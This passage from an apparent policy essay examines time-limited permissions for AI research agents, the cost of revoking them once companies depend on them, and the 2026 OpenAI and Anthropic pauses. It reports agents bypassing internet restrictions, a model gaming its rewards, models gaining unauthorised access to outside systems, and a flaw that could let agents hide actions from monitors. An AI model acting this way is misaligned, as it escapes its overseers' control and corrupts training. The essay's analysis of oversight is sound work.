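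Indian Point Unit 2, a nuclear reactor north of New York City, operated legally for five years after its 40-year licence reached its end date in September 2013. Its owner had applied for renewal in 2007, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't renew the licence until September 2018. An early filing deadline doesn't solve this problem, because the commission already requires owners to apply at least five years ahead to keep operating past the end date during its review, and this owner had applied more than six years ahead.

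The rule that a permission continues while its renewal is pending is fair to applicants, who would otherwise have to shut down because officials were slow. But for research agents, it turns a default-off permission into a default-on one. A three-month permission with a renewal pending for another four months would last seven, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.4 instead of 1.7. A team that expected a refusal would also have a reason to answer questions slowly.

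Section 558(c) doesn't apply to a company's internal permissions, but a company could easily copy it by stating that existing budgets continue during review. The section would probably apply to any future federal licence for research agents. Under the same act, Congress could exempt such a licence only by saying so expressly in a later law.

### What agents should fall back to

A full stop, with agents starting no runs, leaves no doubt that the permission has ended. It is the right response to a serious incident, because the cause may affect small runs as well as large ones. It is too severe for an ordinary missed deadline, because managers would be tempted to renew almost any permission to avoid it, as legislators do when a lapse would be disastrous.

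Automatic reduction to the previous level works better for missed deadlines. The team can continue more slowly, so the approver doesn't have to choose between approving hastily and halting the project. This also follows Quandt's advice to legislatures, in his Archbridge Institute summary, to avoid automatic extensions and make renewal an active choice. However, the previous level may be out of date too. If somebody approved 1,000 chip-hours a year ago for an older model, returning to that budget would mean relying on evidence even older than what had just expired. The team can fall back to the lower budget only if that approval is still in date and covers the current model. Otherwise, a researcher should approve each run.

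Extending a three-month permission once by two weeks to wait for late evidence raises the growth factor only from 1.7 to about 1.8, but six such extensions would nearly double the term.

### Complete terms for the chip-hour budget

For the data-filtering project, the grant might look like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permission | Agents using one named model version may start runs of up to 50 chip-hours each and 3,000 a week in total |
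| Term | 1 April to 30 June |
| Renewal | The team files by 9 June and the approver decides by 23 June |
| Early end | The company replaces the model, or the monitoring staff declare an incident |
| No decision by 30 June | The job scheduler cuts the budget to 1,000 chip-hours if that level is in date for this model; otherwise a researcher approves each run |
| Extension | Once, until 14 July, if the team filed on time and the approver names the missing evidence |
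| After an incident | No new runs until the approver has read the investigation and made a new grant |

Runs under way on 30 June could finish, since none can use more than 50 chip-hours. If the approver misses her 23 June deadline, the request goes to someone more senior, but the end date stays the same.

The review file should start with what agents did under the permission. If they used the full budget in 50-chip-hour runs, they would complete 780 runs in 13 weeks. Under the original conditions, a researcher reads a random tenth of the runs, which would be 78. If she found none that she would have refused, the approver could be 95% confident that she would refuse fewer than 4% of all the runs. That result would support another three months at the same level, but not a much larger budget.

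Besides the permission list, Chan and colleagues propose other useful records that the approver could compare with April's. Counting agents' attempts to subvert their developers' intentions takes more work. Oversight retrospectives, which assess how well reviews caught errors, take the most work, so the team might do one on a small sample of runs. The agents' spending outside the chip-hour cap also belongs in the file.

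Suppose the company introduces a stronger model on 10 May. The old model could keep its budget until 30 June while the project still used it, but a researcher would have to approve every run of the new one at first. The team could test the new model against the spending cap and monitoring during a wait like Anthropic's 14-day trial. If the results were good, the approver might allow it 1,000 chip-hours a week, also until 30 June. By then, the file would contain only a few weeks of the new model's runs, and the old model's 78 runs would provide little evidence about it.

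## Revoking a permission after a company has come to depend on it

By 30 June the data-filtering team's agents could have completed 780 training runs, or 60 a week. If the approver refuses renewal and the lower budget is also out of date, a researcher has to approve every run. At ten minutes a run, that would take ten hours a week, and she probably filled those hours with other work in April. The job scheduler can cut the budget in a second, but the team may need weeks to rearrange its work, and the approver knows this when deciding whether to renew.

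### How dependence forms

People reorganise their work around agents quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite a company figure of around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

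If the permission were revoked, people would have to maintain what the agents had built. Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Comprehension audits could show how much of a company's code its staff don't fully understand.

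People may also lose skills they would need again. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

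In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI tool, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so the tool might not explain the whole drop. Still, both studies suggest that judgment can fade even in experienced people, and judgment is what researchers would need most if they took work back from agents.

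Commitments to outsiders make a permission harder to revoke. If a company has promised customers a new model by March because it expects agents to do most of the work, revoking the agents' permissions means missing the date. The company may also fear falling permanently behind its competitors. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads.

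### What revocation costs

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much output a company would lose. Let *p* be the share of the work that agents have taken over, measured by how long it used to take people, and let *s* be how many times faster the agents do it. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the company revokes all the agents' permissions, its speed falls back to 1, so it loses a share *p*(1 − 1/*s*) of its output. The table assumes agents work 20 times as fast as people.

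| Share of work automated | Speed-up | Output lost if the company revokes everything | Output lost if it takes back a fifth of the automated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 48% | 15% |
| 75% | 3.5 times | 71% | 33% |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 86% | 54% |

The last column is probably the most important for a company with many separate permissions, because it shows that even a narrow permission becomes hard to revoke once agents do nearly everything else. At 90% automation, a fifth of the automated work is 18% of the original total. Doing that 18% by hand would take people longer than the whole job currently takes with agents, so output would fall by more than half.

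These figures assume people can still do the old work at the old speed. If they could do it only half as fast, the loss from revoking everything would rise from 48% to 65% at 50% automation, and from 86% to 92% at 90% automation. The company would then be slower than it was before it had any agents. The formula also assumes that enough people still work there and that the amount of work hasn't grown.

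Nobody outside the companies knows the values of *p* and *s*, but the speed-up alone is enough to calculate the loss. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. If that is right, removing AI would cut their output by about 75%, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

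METR's October estimates imply a smaller loss for the company as a whole. If progress sped up from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, removing AI would reduce the pace to about 1.18, a fall of 38%. The actual fall may be larger, because Anthropic already used some AI during the earlier period. Even so, the gap between 75% and 38% suggests that staff could overestimate how much revoking agents' permissions would slow the company, and argue against it for that reason.

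A company can also replace a suspect model with an older one. Suppose the suspect model works 20 times as fast as people and the older one works five times as fast. At 90% automation, switching to the older model would cut output by 48%, compared with 86% if people took over the work. At 50% automation, switching would cut output by about 13%.

Dependence also changes how much evidence an approver needs. Under the earlier approval formula, if the potential loss is 19 times the benefit, she should refuse a request once the probability of harm reaches 5%. Suppose the team has since rearranged its work around the permission, and losing it would now be five times as bad for the team as never having had it. Under the same formula, she should keep the permission until the probability of harm reaches about 21%. Evidence that would have justified refusing the original request may be too weak to justify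 revocation, even if she is fair. She should therefore account for the likely disruption from revocation when she first decides whether to grant the permission.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their AI work in 2026. The companies made these decisions themselves, and their public accounts of them mostly don't name the person or committee responsible.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions in ways the company's tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access. Staff wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session after examining the whole sequence of actions.

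Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged that the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI hasn't said how long it paused access. It has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt work less often. When the monitor pauses a session, the user, who wants the work finished, decides whether the alarm was false.

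In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

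Part of this pause followed a rule written in advance. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing a model's development at the "Critical" threshold so that it could work out further safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. That was a reasonable way to limit disruption, but it was narrower than pausing the model's development. The new monitoring also adds a lasting demand for computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

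The broadest pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI promised not to restart until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its systems further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

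The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The incident happened 11 days earlier, on 20 September. The company decided on the wider pause only after the incident, so most of the paused work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one of the few connections it had left open for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company patched them and intends to block internet access during frontier training until it considers its safeguards adequate. Training therefore resumed with a narrower permission than before the pause, which is a better result than restarting with the old one.

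Outside confirmation was weaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

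OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after a new safety assessment. Holding back a release costs revenue, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three pauses, which mostly concerned its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, and they went back to a version saved three days earlier. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. Over the summer, it paused higher-risk environments for unreleased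 models for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in evaluations.

The April freeze had the strictest restart conditions. Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before anyone could use it in training again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training longer than they should have.

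During the summer pause, Anthropic built software to detect escape attempts. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or a better version of the software. The company also paused external cyber evaluations, and briefly its internal ones, until it had better isolation and monitoring. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, though these may not detect other problems.

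Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently pause work without outsiders knowing, which makes it hard to count pauses or compare companies.

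In the spring, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most did so by early summer.

| What stopped | How long | Evidence or changes before restart |
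|---|---|---|
| Internal access to OpenAI's long-horizon model | Undisclosed | Replayed sessions with new safeguards |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, August | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Attack tests, wider monitoring, smaller runs |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | At most 11 days | Attack tests, patches, blocked internet access |
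| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | A safety assessment of the newer model |
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments, April | About a month | New certification of repaired environments |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New detection software, manual review |

So companies can stop important work, even when they lose a lot by doing so. But they chose when to stop, which work to include and what evidence was good enough to restart. Anthropic argues that for a pause among several companies to be credible, they have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI said publicly what would lift its September pause, but judged for itself whether it had met those conditions. A company can also change such rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its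 commitment to pause.

Most of the pauses were also partial, and none removed agents from research generally. OpenAI's agents did more work per researcher in November than in mid-August. The pause may have held down their use in September, which would explain part of the jump in October. Nobody has tested whether a frontier company could go three months with people doing the agents' work.

### The Collingridge dilemma

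The technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and people have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now considers models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. Meanwhile, Claude has gone from writing hardly any of Anthropic's merged code to writing more than 90% of it. Anthropic now has much better information for deciding what agents may do, but it also has much more to lose by restricting them.

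Critics think Collingridge drew too sharp a line between early and late. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010) questioned his assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and argued that people can examine what a technology is for before they can observe its effects. This seems right for AI research automation. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect agents to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. People can ask whether that is a good plan before any harm occurs.

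Johan Schot and Arie Rip (1997) favoured influencing a technology throughout its design over trying to control it at one decisive moment. Short-term permissions with regular reviews follow the same idea, since each review happens before the company comes to depend much more on the permission.

It can still be possible to restrict a technology after people have come to depend on it. US regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in 1973 and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Wealthy countries gave up CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, more quickly, ending most production within about nine years of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. This was much easier because industry had developed substitutes for many uses. Even nine years is far too long to take to revoke an AI agent's permission, but the CFC example suggests that a company should have a substitute ready before it needs one.

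Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) complain that later writers remember Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his response to it. Since people can't predict all the effects of a technology, he wanted them to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply.

### Limits on reliance and practice without agents

The most direct way to keep a permission revocable is to cap how much the company relies on agents. Revoking the permission removes a share of output equal to 1 − 1/speed-up, so a company that wants to lose no more than half its output must keep its speed-up to two or less. If agents work 20 times as fast as people, it would have to stop automating at about 53% of the work. Automating 90% would give a speed-up of 6.9, and no company is likely to give that up voluntarily while its rivals continue. A cap would probably need a law that applied to all of them.

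A company could more realistically limit its reliance on any one model by keeping an older model approved, tested and ready to take over. This would help if a problem appeared only in the newer model, but less if both models had the same fault. Anthropic has found that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, so two models trained in the same environments could well share a fault.

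Some people also need to be able to work without agents. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, concerned that heavy use of automation could erode their skills. An AI company could have each researcher work without agents for one day in twenty. Even if agents made her 6.9 times as productive, this would reduce her output by only about 4%. The study of pilots suggests that she should spend the day on work that requires judgment, such as designing an experiment and diagnosing a failed run, since typing code is probably not the skill she would miss most.

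A company needs enough people to keep its systems secure, read the logs, stop dangerous runs and decide which work can wait, but not enough to replace every agent. These people should practice regularly, and managers shouldn't move them to other projects whenever a deadline approaches.

### Rehearsed rollbacks

An attempt to end a permission can fail for simple technical reasons. In OpenAI's September incident, the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were then confused about whether they should stop it. This is partly why the run continued for hours after a person had seen the alert. A rehearsal might have revealed both problems at a quieter time.

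An unrehearsed rollback can make a failure worse. In late July 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which began sending millions of unintended orders when trading opened on 1 August. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old code too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had no adequate written procedures for responding to such an incident.

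Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006, in which staff deliberately disable systems to see whether teams can cope. An AI company could do the same with permissions. For the chip-hour budget, someone outside the team might, without warning, suspend the agents' ability to start runs for two ordinary working days. They would record how long the last run took to stop, whether any agent kept access through another account, which other systems broke, and whether a researcher could approve the urgent runs by hand.

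A two-day drill wouldn't show whether the team could manage for two months, because people can postpone difficult work until it ends, so the company should occasionally hold a longer drill on one project. Agents may run the monitoring or security tools that everyone else depends on. Discovering such a dependency would be one of the drill's most useful results, but the company also needs rules for stopping the drill safely.

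Restoring an earlier version of a model is a separate task. Anthropic lost only three days of training in February because staff noticed the problem early and had a saved version from before it began. If they had noticed three months later, they would have had to discard three months of training or try to correct the model's behaviour without knowing everything it had learned. Saving more versions isn't enough, because how far back a company can realistically go depends on how quickly it detects problems.

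### What bank resolution plans achieved

Governments faced a similar problem with large banks in 2008, when they rescued several because letting them collapse would have done too much damage. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required the largest US banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. If a bank doesn't fix an inadequate plan, the two agencies can require it to hold more capital, restrict its growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

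Regulators have used some of these powers. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo still hadn't fixed its plan by December, so they barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies until it submitted an acceptable plan the following spring. Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that living wills raised the affected banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign that investors expected less government help. The estimate is not conclusive because it depends on comparing these banks with a constructed group of others.

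Actual bank failures are less encouraging. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan, under a separate FDIC rule, in December 2022 and failed three months later, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The FDIC found no buyer over the first weekend, and the government protected all depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit.

That same month, Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but instead arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS, with public guarantees. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that following the plan would have triggered an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among major economies, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. Nobody can know who was right, but officials who doubt a plan in a crisis will look for an alternative. None of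 the largest US banks has failed since the first living wills in 2012, so their plans haven't been fully tested either.

An AI company's wind-down plan could be much simpler than a bank's. It would list every important system that agents maintain, the person who could take each one over, and the order in which work should stop. It would also identify the customers and safety tasks that couldn't wait. An outside body should be able to reject the plan and, as with Wells Fargo, stop the company from expanding its agents' permissions until it fixed the plan.

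EU financial rules address a situation closer to a company's dependence on AI agents. Since January 2025, they have required banks and other financial firms to keep tested exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The rules are too recent to have much of a record, but they cover the more common case, in which the firm survives and has to keep operating without something it relied on.

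The plan should also include steps less drastic than removing every agent, which executives would probably refuse to do, much as Swiss officials refused to use their own plan. A company could start by planning how people would run its monitoring and security for two weeks while agents kept read-only access. This is small enough to rehearse in full every year with an outside evaluator present.
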